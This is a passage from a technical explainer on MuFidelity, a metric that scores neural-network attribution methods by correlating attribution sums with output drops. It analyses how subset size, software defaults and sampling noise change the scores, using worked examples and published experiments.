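Multiplying all attributions by a positive number does not change MuFidelity, because the correlation divides by the standard deviation of the sums. Adding a constant c to every attribution does not change it either, because each sum over k features increases by the same amount, kc, and the correlation subtracts the mean. If the subsets had different sizes, adding c could change the score.

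Ignoring scale is useful for comparing methods that produce numbers in different units, but ignoring an added constant is harder to defend. Read as contributions, the third vector in the table wrongly implies that feature 1 has no effect and that each of the other three lowers the score, yet it scores as well as A. Bhatt and colleagues write that the change in output should be proportional to the sum of the attributions, which would rule this vector out, but any rising straight line gives a perfect correlation, whether or not it passes through zero. MuFidelity therefore cannot show that a particular feature counted for or against a prediction, or that the attributions add up to the right total.

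Squared error, by contrast, can penalize a wrong scale more than a wrong pattern. The uniform vector (1, 1, 1, 1) doesn't show which features matter, but it has much lower infidelity than 2A, which has the right pattern at the wrong scale.

The vector (5, 4, 4, 1) greatly exaggerates features 2 and 3 without changing the ranking. Deletion and insertion miss this error, and only the two metrics that use magnitudes, including MuFidelity, detect it. But (1000, 3, 3, 2) exaggerates feature 1 far more, and its MuFidelity score is barely lower. Once feature 1 outweighs everything else, the sums fall into two groups, those with feature 1 and those without, and widening the gap between them barely changes the correlation. The nearly uniform vector (1.001, 1, 1, 1) also scores 0.926, because its sums fall into the same two groups.

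Taking absolute values can do much more damage. Consider a model in which features 1, 2 and 3 each raise the score by 1 and feature 4 lowers it by 3, independently of one another. The attribution (1, 1, 1, −3) is exactly right and has a MuFidelity of 1 at every subset size from 1 to 3. Its absolute values, (1, 1, 1, 3), have a MuFidelity of −1 at all three sizes, because the subsets with the largest sums are those whose removal raises the score. Deletion and insertion scores also get worse, since feature 4 moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

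Some methods produce only absolute values. Saliency maps, for example, are the absolute values of the gradients. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison because these maps cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

MuFidelity is undefined when either the sums or the drops are all equal, since the formula then divides zero by zero. A uniform attribution always has this problem, even when it is correct. If four features each contribute 1 independently, (1, 1, 1, 1) describes the model perfectly, but its MuFidelity is undefined. The same happens if masking changes the score so little that the recorded drops are all zero. Experimenters have to decide whether to leave such inputs out of the average or count them as zero.

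MuFidelity is also undefined at k = d, because only one subset contains all the features and a correlation needs at least two different points. Sensitivity-n is still defined at this size, where it requires the attributions to add up to the total drop in score, which is true in A and C but not in B.

Deletion and insertion also test different subsets of features from MuFidelity. A's deletion run masks feature 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, then all four, so it includes only one of the six possible pairs. MuFidelity at k = 2 uses all six, and each feature appears in three of them. It therefore masks low-ranked features as often as high-ranked ones, often while the most important features are still present. However, MuFidelity at a single k tests only one subset size, while a full deletion run covers every size.

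### Software and default settings

The name MuFidelity comes from software. In *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020), Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues used "Fidelity" for the property that Bhatt and colleagues call faithfulness. They considered it a limitation that an explanation could have high fidelity to a model that makes random predictions. This is hardly a fault in a faithfulness metric, since a bad model can still be explained accurately, but it means that a high score is not evidence that the model is good.

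Fel, Hervier and colleagues (2022), in *Xplique*, then presented an open-source library with more than 14 attribution methods and several metrics for evaluating them. The documentation for Xplique quotes Bhatt and colleagues' definition and calls the metric MuFidelity, apparently by spelling out the Greek letter in μ_F and adding "fidelity". Users can set:

- the grid size, which is 9 by default, so that each image is divided into 81 cells (users can also turn the grid off and mask individual pixels)
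- the share of the image to mask, 20% by default, or about 16 of the 81 cells
- the number of subsets per input, 200 by default
- the fill value, which is 0 by default but can also be a function of the input

Other libraries implement the same metric with different defaults. Quantus calls it Faithfulness Correlation, and BEExAI calls it simply faithfulness.

| Setting | Xplique | Quantus | BEExAI |
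|---|---|---|---|
| Subset size | 20% of a 9 by 9 grid | 224 features | chosen by the user |
| Subsets per input | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Fill value | 0 | black | 0 |
| Coefficient | "correlation" | Pearson | Pearson |

The score depends on which correlation coefficient is used. For A at k = 2, Pearson's coefficient is 0.934, while Spearman's, which correlates ranks instead of values, is 0.818. Anyone comparing results from different libraries should check the code for the coefficient each one uses.

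Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that normalisation and the choice between signed and unsigned attributions usually have a large influence on metrics. Dividing attributions by a positive maximum does not affect this metric, but their signs matter a great deal. Quantus keeps the signs by default, although the usage example in its documentation takes absolute values.

The choice between logits and probabilities is also unsettled. According to Xplique's *API* page, some papers use logits for MuFidelity and probabilities for deletion and insertion, and the choice affects which methods rank best. By default, the library uses the model's output as it is.

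On real images, scores can be far below the 0.934 of the worked example. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, used the library to compare nine methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet50, the scores ranged from −0.037 to 0.191, with 0.112 for Integrated Gradients and 0.074 for RISE. For a single input, a correlation of 0.1 means that the attribution sums account for about 1% of the variance in the drops. Interactions between features can keep the score of even the best possible attribution well below 1, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the attribution is poor.

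Subset size is the setting that differs most between the libraries. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, 16 grid cells cover about 9,900 pixels, 44 times the 224 that Quantus masks by default.

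## How subset size changes what MuFidelity rewards

Changing the subset size can reverse the ranking of two attributions, even when there is no sampling error. The four-feature model has four subsets of size 1, six of size 2 and four of size 3, so an experimenter can check them all. These are the exact MuFidelity scores:

| Attribution | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (5, 1.5, 1.5, 1) | 0.947 | 0.934 | 0.883 |
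| B: (5, 0, 0, 1) | 1.000 | 0.884 | 0.686 |
| C: (5, 3, 0, 1) | 0.789 | 0.779 | 0.736 |

B goes from first place to last, although the model and the attributions stay the same. This happens because features 2 and 3 are redundant, so they lower the score only when both are masked. No subset of size 1 contains both, but one in six subsets of size 2 and half of the subsets of size 3 do. B gives both features 0, which is right for subsets of size 1 and increasingly wrong for larger ones.

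### The best attribution at each size

Suppose that the drop in score is a sum of single effects and pair effects:

Δ(S) = Σ aᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the features in S and the second over the pairs in S. The single effect aᵢ is the drop from masking feature i alone. The pair effect wᵢⱼ is the extra drop from masking i and j together, beyond their single effects. In the four-feature model, a = (5, 0, 0, 1), w₂₃ = 3 and the other pair effects are zero.

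The attribution with the highest MuFidelity at size k is then

φᵢ(k) = aᵢ + ((k − 1)/(d − 2)) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ,

for any k from 1 to d − 1, up to a positive factor and an added constant. The derivation compares subsets that differ in only one feature:

1. Take two features i and l, and a set T of k − 1 of the other d − 2 features. T with i added and T with l added are both subsets of size k.
2. The attribution sums of these two subsets differ by φᵢ − φₗ, whatever T is. Their drops differ by an amount that can depend on T.
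3. The least-squares fit, which also has the highest correlation, sets φᵢ − φₗ to the average difference in drops over all possible sets T.
4. That difference is aᵢ − aₗ plus the pair effects of i with the members of T, minus those of l with the members of T.
5. Any other feature j belongs to T in a fraction (k − 1)/(d − 2) of cases, so the average includes this fraction of each pair effect. The effect wᵢₗ appears in the formula for both features and cancels.

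In the four-feature model, the fraction is 0 at k = 1, 1/2 at k = 2 and 1 at k = 3. The best attribution is therefore (5, 0, 0, 1) at k = 1, which is B, and (5, 1.5, 1.5, 1) at k = 2, which is A. At k = 3 it is (5, 3, 3, 1), which is none of the three and scores 1. A's score of 0.934 is the highest possible at k = 2.

The scores of all other attributions follow from the best one. Because every feature appears in equally many subsets, and so does every pair, MuFidelity splits into two factors:

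μ_F = Rₖ × corr(φ, φ(k)).

Rₖ is the highest score any attribution can reach at size k, and the second factor is the ordinary correlation between the d numbers in φ and those in φ(k). For B at k = 2, the correlation with A is 0.947, and multiplying it by 0.934 gives the 0.884 in the table. Because Rₖ depends on the model and the input but not on the attribution, MuFidelity ranks attributions on a single input only by their correlation with φ(k).

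At the two extremes, φ(k) has a simple meaning, even when interactions involve more than two features. At k = 1, it is how much the score falls when one feature is removed from the full input. At k = d − 1, it is how much the score rises when one feature is added to a fully masked input. Between these extremes, φ(k) shifts from the first quantity to the second. Covert and colleagues list both quantities among existing ways to compute attributions.

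Features that work only in combination have negative pair effects, which can change the scores far more. For the bank's applicant from the first section, the short credit history and the heavy credit use have single effects of 4 each, but masking both removes only 4, so their pair effect is −4. The best attribution goes from (4, 4, 3, 2.5) at k = 1 to (2, 2, 3, 2.5) at k = 2 and (0, 0, 3, 2.5) at k = 3, so these two features drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

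| Attribution for the loan applicant | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal: (4, 4, 3, 2.5) | 1.000 | −0.342 | −0.920 |
| Shapley values: (2, 2, 3, 2.5) | −0.754 | 0.453 | 0.952 |

Both vectors are reasonable descriptions of the model, yet each has a negative score at some subset size. The score of 0.453 is the highest possible at k = 2, so even the best attribution accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the drops.

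If the model is additive, all pair effects are zero and φ(k) is the vector of single effects at every size. Rₖ is then 1, and each attribution has the same score at every k. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) proves a result of this kind for a version of MuFidelity that masks concepts, which are patterns in a network's internal activations, instead of pixels. In the network's penultimate layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, and four methods, including Integrated Gradients and RISE, all reach the best possible score.

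Whether a model is additive also depends on the units. If an experimenter always masks features 2 and 3 together as one unit, the four-feature model becomes additive, with effects of 5, 3 and 1. On these units, A and C both add up to (5, 3, 1) and B adds up to (5, 0, 1). At every subset size, A and C score 1 and B scores 0.756.

### The Sensitivity-n experiments

In 2017, before MuFidelity had its name, Ancona and colleagues measured how the correlation changes with subset size. They were prompted by a disagreement between two attribution methods on a handwritten zero that a network had classified correctly. Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle of the digit, but Occlusion-1, which masks one pixel at a time and records the drop in the score, did not. When they deleted pixels in order of attribution, Occlusion-1's ranking lowered the score faster at first,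 but after about 20 pixels Integrated Gradients' ranking had lowered it further. They suggested that the pixels in the middle matter little individually but a lot together, like the redundant pair in the four-feature model.

To test this more widely, they compared five methods: Occlusion-1, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. The subsets ranged from a single feature to about 80% of all features. They used:

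- MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each trained with four different activation functions
- CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a simple convolutional network
- ImageNet, with the much larger Inception V3 network
- IMDB film reviews, with a shallow fully connected network and an LSTM, a type of network that reads the words in sequence

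In every experiment, Occlusion-1 had a perfect correlation for single features, and the correlation fell steadily as the subsets grew. On simple models, it still did fairly well for medium-sized subsets. Ancona and colleagues concluded that Occlusion-1 was best at finding the few most important features, and recommended Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or relevance propagation for capturing joint effects.

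The formula for φ(k) explains much of this. Occlusion-1 computes φ(1) by definition, so its score is 1 at k = 1 and tends to fall as pair effects count for more. Integrated Gradients with a reference input of zero splits a product of two features equally between them, so it matches φ(k) at k = d/2 for a model with only single-feature terms and such products. Real networks have more complicated interactions, so this only suggests why Integrated Gradients should catch up with Occlusion-1 as the subsets grow, not where the curves should cross.

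The shallow network for film reviews illustrates the additive case. All five methods had the maximum correlation at almost every subset size, and Ancona and colleagues inferred that each word contributed to the output independently of its context. With the LSTM, which multiplies signals internally, DeepLIFT's results no longer matched those of Integrated Gradients. On Inception V3, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether a feature counted for or against the class.

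These results are weak evidence about which method to use on a current model, because they are nearly a decade old and the researchers used only zero as the fill value. The decline of Occlusion-1 is more general because it follows from how the method and the metric are defined.

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, found a similar pattern on two larger image networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They were testing their own method, which adds noise inside the network and measures how much information each region must supply to preserve the prediction. When they masked individual pixels, all methods had correlations below about 0.1 and were hard to tell apart. Masking tiles of 8 by 8 pixels raised the correlations to as much as 0.3 over most of the range of subset sizes. Occlusion with tiles of the same size had a perfect correlation for the smallest subsets, but above about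 2,000 masked pixels their method had the highest correlations on both networks.

### Mixing subset sizes

An experimenter could avoid choosing k by drawing subsets of many sizes and computing a single correlation over all of them. But larger subsets usually have both larger drops and larger attribution sums, so part of the correlation would come from size alone.

The effect is easy to see with the Shapley kernel, a way of choosing subsets that gives each subset of size t a probability proportional to

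1 / [C(d, t) · t · (d − t)],

where C(d, t) is the number of subsets of size t. It favours very small and very large subsets. For four features, sizes 1, 2 and 3 have total probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

| Attribution | k = 2 only | Shapley kernel |
|---|---|---|
| A: (5, 1.5, 1.5, 1) | 0.934 | 0.960 |
| B: (5, 0, 0, 1) | 0.884 | 0.883 |
| C: (5, 3, 0, 1) | 0.779 | 0.880 |
| A minus 5: (0, −3.5, −3.5, −4) | 0.934 | −0.223 |
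| Uniform: (1, 1, 1, 1) | undefined | 0.723 |

One advantage of mixing sizes is that adding a constant to every attribution changes the score, so the misleading vector "A minus 5" no longer scores as well as A. But the uniform vector scores 0.723 even though it doesn't distinguish between features. A score from mixed sizes therefore looks better than it is unless the experimenter compares it with the score of a uniform attribution.

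Shanklin and colleagues prove that a correlation weighted in this way can reproduce a ranking by Shapley values. Their proof concerns notices that give a fixed number of reasons for refusing a loan. They draw random sets of factors from the Shapley kernel and, for each set, measure the drop in score and the fraction of the notice's reasons that the set contains. The correlation between these two quantities ranks all notices of the same length in exactly the same order as their average Shapley contributions.

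The proof writes each factor's Shapley value as a weighted sum of score drops. Among sets of size t, those containing the factor get a larger weight, and the difference between the two weights is proportional to the Shapley kernel. Apart from a scale and a constant shared by all factors, the Shapley value is therefore the average, under the kernel, of the drop multiplied by 1 if the set contains the factor and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the factors in a notice gives the covariance between the drop and the fraction of the notice's reasons included in the set, again apart from a scale and a constant. This fraction has the same mean and variance for all notices of equal length, so ranking them by correlation instead of covariance gives the same order.

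The result does not extend to arbitrary attribution vectors, whose sums can have different means and variances. But the best attribution under the Shapley kernel is still the vector of Shapley values, up to an added constant. Subsets of intermediate size vary more in which features they contain, and the kernel draws them less often by just enough to give every size equal influence on the differences between features, so the best vector is the plain average of φ(1), φ(2), …, φ(d − 1). In the four-feature model, the average of (5, 0, 0, 1), (5, 1.5, 1.5, 1) and (5, 3, 3, 1) is (5, 1.5, 1.5, 1), which is A.

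This link between Shapley values and curve fitting is older than machine-learning explanations. Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, trace it to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988 on approximating a cooperative game by a sum of individual contributions. Weighting the subsets differently gives different attributions. Covert and colleagues show that weighting all subsets equally gives the Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect over all sets of other features instead of over all orderings of the features. Mixing sizes therefore replaces the choice of a single size k with a choice of weights for all sizes.

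### Choosing a size

A small k suits questions about changing one feature at a time. Shanklin and colleagues note that if the loan applicant's credit use had been misreported, correcting that entry alone would lower the log-odds by 4, yet a notice based on Shapley values would give the applicant no reason to check it. Small subsets also leave most of the input intact. *WeightedSHAP* (2022), which studies how to weight subset sizes when computing attributions, notes that the effect of removing a feature from a nearly complete input can carry more signal. However, averaging over sizes can reduce the estimation error.

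However, single removals miss redundancy, as B does, and photographs contain a lot of it. The test is also circular at k = 1, because the d single removals are already the best attribution and the score only measures how closely a method resembles them. Schulz and colleagues found that occlusion with 8 by 8 tiles scored perfectly on the smallest subsets, but on ResNet-50 its area between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first deletion curves was only 0.162, compared with 0.401 for Integrated Gradients.

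An intermediate k includes joint effects without giving each feature full credit for them. At k = d/2, each feature in a pair gets half of the pair's joint effect, as with Shapley values. This is the best argument for a particular size, but it holds only for pairs. When three features have a joint effect, each receives (k − 1)(k − 2)/((d − 2)(d − 3)) of it, which is close to 1/4 at k = d/2 if there are many features, while Shapley values would give each 1/3. In general, no single size rewards Shapley values exactly, so using them as the standard requires combining sizes.

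By default, the software libraries mask well under half of the units. Xplique masks about 16 of 81 cells, so φ(k) includes 15/79, or 19%, of each pair effect. Quantus masks 224 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, which includes only 0.4%. Unless each pixel interacts with very many others, that setting is close to a test of single-pixel removal. Masking 224 pixels of an MNIST digit, which has only 784, would include 29%. Experimenters should therefore report what the units are and what share of them they mask, because the same k can include very different shares of each pair effect.

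MuFidelity measures something somewhat different at each subset size k, so it is usually better to report a curve over k than a single score. *AttributionLab* (2023), for example, plots the correlation for subsets from one pixel up to the whole image. An additive model would produce flat curves. When two methods' curves cross, as those of A and B do, the choice of k determines which method scores higher. Each additional size requires another N runs of the model, so ten sizes with Xplique's default of 200 subsets take 2,000 masked runs per input instead of 200. The points on the curve also differ in precision, because sampling noise depends on subset size.

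## How subset size affects the signal-to-noise ratio

MuFidelity usually uses a random sample of subsets, so repeating the calculation on the same input gives a somewhat different score each time. Larger subsets can make the score steadier only if they strengthen the correlation between attribution sums and drops in the model's output, and in some models they weaken it.

### Measuring the noise

Gevaert and colleagues calculated the score of each image 100 times, with new random subsets each time, and divided the squared mean of the 100 scores by their variance:

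SNR = μ² / σ².

This is the signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 1, the standard deviation of an image's scores is typically as large as their mean. At a ratio of 100, the mean is ten times the standard deviation.

They also calculated the noise fraction of variance, which is the variance of repeated scores for the same image divided by the variance of all scores for all images. If the true scores of different images have a standard deviation of 0.05 and repeated scores for one image have a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise fraction is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8. In this example, 80% of the variance comes from the choice of subsets and 20% from real differences between images.

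The experiment compared Sensitivity-n, which is the same calculation as MuFidelity, with a new version called Seg-Sensitivity-n. The new version first divides the image into segments of neighbouring pixels, then masks random sets of whole segments. Each run used 100 random subsets. Gevaert and colleagues tested both versions on the same 256 images from each of eight datasets:

- MNIST and FashionMNIST, with greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels
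- CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with colour images of 32 by 32 pixels
- ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365, with colour images of 224 by 224 pixels

The segment version had the higher signal-to-noise ratio on all eight datasets. The difference was large on the three with 224 by 224 pixel images and smaller on the others. The pixel version also had a much larger noise fraction, mainly on the large images. The paper plots these results without listing the ratios. Its text doesn't name the attribution method that produced the scores or give n, so it is unclear whether the two versions masked similar shares of each image.

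### Why masking segments helped

Gevaert and colleagues had predicted this result. They argued that the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of features, so a sample of 100 subsets becomes exponentially less representative as images get larger. An image has far fewer segments than pixels, so 100 subsets of segments should be more representative.

The prediction was right, but the explanation is doubtful. A standard approximation for the sampling error of a correlation is

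SE(r) ≈ (1 − r²) / √(N − 1),

where r is the true correlation over all subsets of size k, and N is the number of subsets drawn. The number of possible subsets does not appear in it. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

The number of possible subsets affects the sampling error only if the sample includes a sizeable share of them. An MNIST digit has 784 one-pixel subsets, and drawing 100 of them without repeats lowers the error by only 7%. Grouping pixels into segments reduces the number of subsets, but an image with 100 segments still has about 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets of ten segments, so a sample of 100 is a tiny fraction of them.

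Dividing the squared correlation by the squared error gives

SNR ≈ r² (N − 1) / (1 − r²)².

With 100 subsets, the ratio depends steeply on the correlation:

| True correlation | Sampling error | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.091 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 44 |
| 0.7 | 0.051 | 187 |
| 0.9 | 0.019 | 2,220 |

The approximation can be far off unless the sums and drops are roughly bell-shaped. For attribution A in the four-feature model at k = 2, it gives an error of 0.013 with 100 random draws, while a calculation from the six actual pairs gives about 0.007. Either way, the error depends only on the pattern of the points and on N, not on the number of possible subsets.

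The gain from segments must therefore come mainly from a stronger correlation. Schulz and colleagues found correlations of at most about 0.1 when they masked single pixels, but up to 0.3 when they masked tiles. With 100 subsets, a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 11.

The correlation is stronger partly because random sets of scattered pixels are too similar to each other. When an experimenter divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 100 segments of about 502 pixels and masks 20% of all pixels at random, every mask removes nearly the same share of each segment, about 20% with a standard deviation of only 1.8 percentage points. Masking 20 whole segments instead removes all of those segments and leaves the rest intact. If the attribution is uniform within each segment, this makes the variance of the attribution sums about 500 times as large, so a real relationship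 with the drops is much easier to detect.

In general, the variance increases by a factor roughly equal to the number of pixels per segment. With 100 segments, this factor is about 502 for the largest images in the experiment, but only about 8 for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. This difference would explain why segments helped less on small images, regardless of the number of possible subsets.

Segments also average out errors in the attribution. Suppose all pixels in a segment have the same true effect, each pixel's attribution has an independent error, and pixel attributions correlate with the true effects at only 0.2. Adding up 502 pixels multiplies the variance of the true effects by 502² but the variance of the errors by only 502, which raises the correlation between segment totals and true effects to 0.98. Real errors are rarely independent between neighbouring pixels, so the actual gain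 should be smaller.

### How k changes the correlation

The experiment changed the units, so it doesn't directly show what happens when an experimenter masks more of the same units. To work that out, start with the attribution sums. Over all subsets of size k, they have variance

Var(Σ φᵢ) = [k(d − k)/(d − 1)] σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the d attributions. The derivation is short:

1. Subtract the mean from every attribution. This lowers all sums by the same amount, so their variance stays the same.
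2. Each feature belongs to a random subset with probability p = k/d, so the indicator for its membership has variance p(1 − p).
3. Including one feature leaves less room for the others. The indicators of any two features therefore have covariance −p(1 − p)/(d − 1).
4. Because the centred attributions add up to zero, the products of all different pairs add up to −Σ φᵢ². The variance of the sum is therefore p(1 − p)[1 + 1/(d − 1)] Σ φᵢ², which simplifies to the formula.

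Attribution A has a variance of 2.5625. At k = 2, the factor is 2 × 2/3, and multiplying the variance by it gives 3.417. This matches the value from the six pairs, 20.5/6. The factor is largest when half of the features are masked, and it is the same for k and d − k.

The effect of k depends on why the sums and drops disagree. A larger variance in the sums doesn't necessarily mean a stronger correlation, because the drops may vary more too.

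#### Errors in the attributions of an additive model

In an additive model, an attribution has the same score at every subset size, even if some of its values are wrong, because the factor k(d − k)/(d − 1) appears in both variances and in the covariance and cancels. By the approximation above, the signal-to-noise ratio is therefore also the same at every subset size.

Very small subsets can still be less reliable if a few features dominate the model. If one feature out of 100 has nearly all the influence and a run uses 100 random subsets of size 1, there is a 37% chance that the run never masks that feature and its score depends entirely on minor features. With subsets of size 20, about 20 of the 100 subsets include the dominant feature.

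#### Noise that does not grow with k

Now suppose that each drop equals the attribution sum plus random noise whose variance is the same at every subset size. With V = k(d − k)/(d − 1), and τ² for the noise variance divided by the variance of the attributions, the correlation is

r = √[V/(V + τ²)].

As an illustration, take 100 features, 100 subsets and noise with 25 times the variance of the attributions.

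| k | Correlation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 49 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 105 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 201 |
| 90 | 0.52 | 49 |

Here, larger subsets improve the signal-to-noise ratio a great deal until they contain half of the features. Beyond that, the sums become more alike again, so k = 90 is no better than k = 10.

It is hard to say how often real noise behaves this way. A trained network normally returns the same output for the same input, so the noise must come from elsewhere. Random fill values are an obvious source, but they usually add more noise as the experimenter masks more features. If each masked feature contributes independent noise, again with 25 times the variance of the attributions, the signal-to-noise ratio halves between k = 1 and k = 50, and the correlation falls from 0.20 to 0.14. A network can also respond erratically to exactly which parts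 of an image are masked. This affects the correlation in the same way as noise, and only measurements can show how it changes with k.

#### Interactions between features

Interactions between features make the drops in the model's output differ from any sum of attributions, and larger subsets contain more interactions. The number of feature pairs rises from 45 in a subset of 10 features to 1,225 in a subset of 50.

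Another example has 100 features, and each pair has an independent random joint effect. These pair effects have mean zero and one twentieth the variance of the single-feature effects. The table shows the approximate correlation for two attributions, with the signal-to-noise ratio for 100 subsets in brackets.

| Attribution | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when one feature alone is masked | 1.00 (no noise) | 0.90 (2,050) | 0.60 (84) |
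| Shapley values | 0.67 (149) | 0.74 (257) | 0.89 (1,650) |

For the same model, larger subsets make the first attribution's scores much noisier and the Shapley values' scores much steadier. This is because the attribution that scores highest on MuFidelity changes with subset size, as the previous section showed, and an attribution's scores get noisier the further it is from the highest-scoring one. No subset size therefore minimises noise for every method.

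### What the ratio leaves out

The signal-to-noise ratio depends on the attribution as well as the metric. A random attribution has a true correlation of about zero, so its ratio is close to zero even when the metric is precise, for example when repeated scores, each computed from 10,000 subsets, all fall between −0.02 and 0.02. A low ratio can therefore mean either that the metric is noisy or that the attribution is poor. The standard deviation of repeated scores is a better measure of precision because it does not depend on how far the mean is from zero.

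Because the mean is squared, strongly negative scores also have high ratios. With 100 subsets, a correlation of −0.9 has the same ratio as one of 0.9. For the bank's applicant, single removal scores −0.920 at k = 3. A metric could produce that score very reliably, but that reliability would not be a reason to trust the attribution.

A metric can also be stable without separating good methods from bad ones. The uniform attribution scores 0.723 over mixed subset sizes, although it does not distinguish between features. By the approximation above, 100 subsets would give that score a signal-to-noise ratio of about 230. The noise fraction does not solve the problem, because it compares noise with differences between images rather than differences between methods.

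A metric can separate two methods if the difference between their scores is large compared with how much that difference varies over repeated runs. Using the same subsets for both methods usually reduces this variation, because an unusual sample tends to raise or lower both scores together.

### More subsets, larger subsets or larger units

Drawing more subsets reduces the noise without changing what MuFidelity rewards. The signal-to-noise ratio rises in proportion to N − 1, but halving the sampling error takes about four times as many model runs. For a single input with a true score of 0.1, the default numbers of subsets in three libraries give these approximate errors:

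| Library | Subsets per input | Sampling error | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xplique | 200 | 0.07 | 2.0 |
| Quantus | 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| BEExAI | 20 | 0.23 | 0.2 |

None of these defaults can reliably distinguish a score of 0.1 from zero on one input. It takes about 400 subsets to reduce the standard error to 0.05, which puts such a score two standard errors above zero. For a true score of 0.9, 16 subsets give the same precision.

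The computing time depends heavily on the model. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) timed RISE, which makes 500 masked runs per image, on three networks that link images with text or other media. On one graphics card, it took 2.0 seconds per image with a version of CLIP, 11.2 seconds with ImageBind and 67.5 seconds with LanguageBind. At those speeds, testing 200 subsets on each of 5,000 images would take about 1, 6 and 37 hours respectively. Raising N to 2,000 would increase LanguageBind's time to more than two weeks.

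For comparing averages over a dataset, extra images are usually a better use of model runs than extra subsets, because they reduce both the noise from random subsets and the uncertainty from differences between images. With 200 subsets and a true score of 0.1, the subset noise in an average over 100 images is only 0.007, much smaller than the gap of 0.038 that Kasmi and colleagues found between Integrated Gradients and RISE on 100 photographs. However, every extra image also needs a new attribution from each method, which can take more computation than the metric itself.

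Raising k requires no extra runs. In the illustration with constant noise, 100 subsets of 50 features give a ratio of 201, and matching that with subsets of 10 features would take about 400 subsets. But a larger k changes which attribution scores best, and large masks can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Most of the improvement in correlation comes by k = 20, where it reaches 0.63, up from 0.20 at k = 1. Going on to k = 50 adds only 0.08.

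Larger units don't require extra runs either, and they are the only one of these changes supported here by a published experiment. However, they prevent the metric from detecting errors in how an attribution divides credit within a unit, such as C's unequal split between features 2 and 3.

An experimenter also has to decide how to combine the attributions within a unit. Gevaert and colleagues average them over a segment's pixels, which can misrank segments of different sizes. Suppose one segment has 100 pixels with an attribution of 0.01 each, and another has 10 pixels with 0.05 each. In an additive model where these attributions are the pixels' true effects, masking the first segment lowers the score by 1 and masking the second lowers it by 0.5, but the second has the higher average. Summing the attributions avoids this problem. The paper's formula also uses absolute values, although the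 text describes an ordinary average. Applying the formula as written would count evidence against a class as evidence for it.

The best unit depends partly on the attribution methods. Coarse heatmaps such as those of Grad-CAM cannot distinguish single pixels, so *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) masks regions instead when evaluating them. Gevaert and colleagues found that coarse and fine-grained methods did well on different metrics, and suggest that researchers may need to evaluate the two groups differently. A ranking based on large segments alone could favour coarse methods because it ignores the detail that finer methods add.

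The size of the units and k together determine how often each part of the input is masked. With Quantus's default settings, about 64% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image are never masked, so their attributions don't affect the score. Xplique's defaults mask each of the 81 grid cells about 40 times.

If the input has few features, the experimenter can avoid the problem by testing every subset. Even with 11 features, there are at most 462 subsets of any one size.

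### What software and recent papers report

When a user sets up the metric, Quantus prints a warning that the result is likely to be sensitive to the fill value, the subset size and the number of runs.

A tutorial for the library demonstrates this on 200 CIFAR-10 images and a small network with 61% accuracy. It scores four attribution methods using subsets of 2, 52 and 102 pixels, two fill values, and both Pearson's and Spearman's correlation, for 12 combinations of settings. The ranking of the methods changes considerably across these combinations. Occlusion ranks first, second, third and fourth in three combinations each. Saliency ranks last in eight combinations but second in two.

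The tutorial shows that settings can change a ranking, but it is weak evidence about subset size. It uses only 10 subsets per image, which gives a sampling error of about 0.33 for a single image with a weak correlation. Averaging over 200 images reduces this to about 0.024. In one combination with two-pixel subsets, the Pearson scores were 0.020 for saliency, 0.079 for occlusion and 0.081 for Integrated Gradients. The difference between the last two is far smaller than the noise, so repeating the test with the same settings could easily reverse their order. The tutorial records only one run of each combination, so readers can't separate this noise from the effect of k. It also never masks more than a tenth of the image's 1,024 pixels.

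Recent papers vary in how much they report about these settings. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) reports both the number of runs (100) and the subset size (six features). It uses the same subset size for images of 64 pixels, a medical dataset with 20 features and a wine dataset with 11. By the formula in the previous section, the best-scoring attribution then includes 8%, 28% and 56% of each pair effect, respectively, so the scores on the three datasets don't measure quite the same thing. The wine data has only 462 subsets of six features, and testing all of them would have removed the sampling noise.

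Gajewski and colleagues took their settings from the original papers and an existing benchmark, then adjusted them "to ensure an appropriate distribution of scores". This is a risky way to choose k, because a wide spread of scores may come from noise, and a setting may separate the methods more clearly because it favors a different kind of attribution.

Chen and colleagues calculated MuFidelity with Xplique on 5,000 ImageNet images per model, but they don't give k or N in their description of the metric. On CLIP, their own method scored 0.3334, RISE 0.3244 and HSIC-Attribution 0.3232. If they used the library's default of N = 200 subsets, the subset noise in each average is about 0.0009. Their method's lead of 0.009 over RISE is well above that noise, but the gap of 0.0012 between RISE and HSIC-Attribution is close to it.

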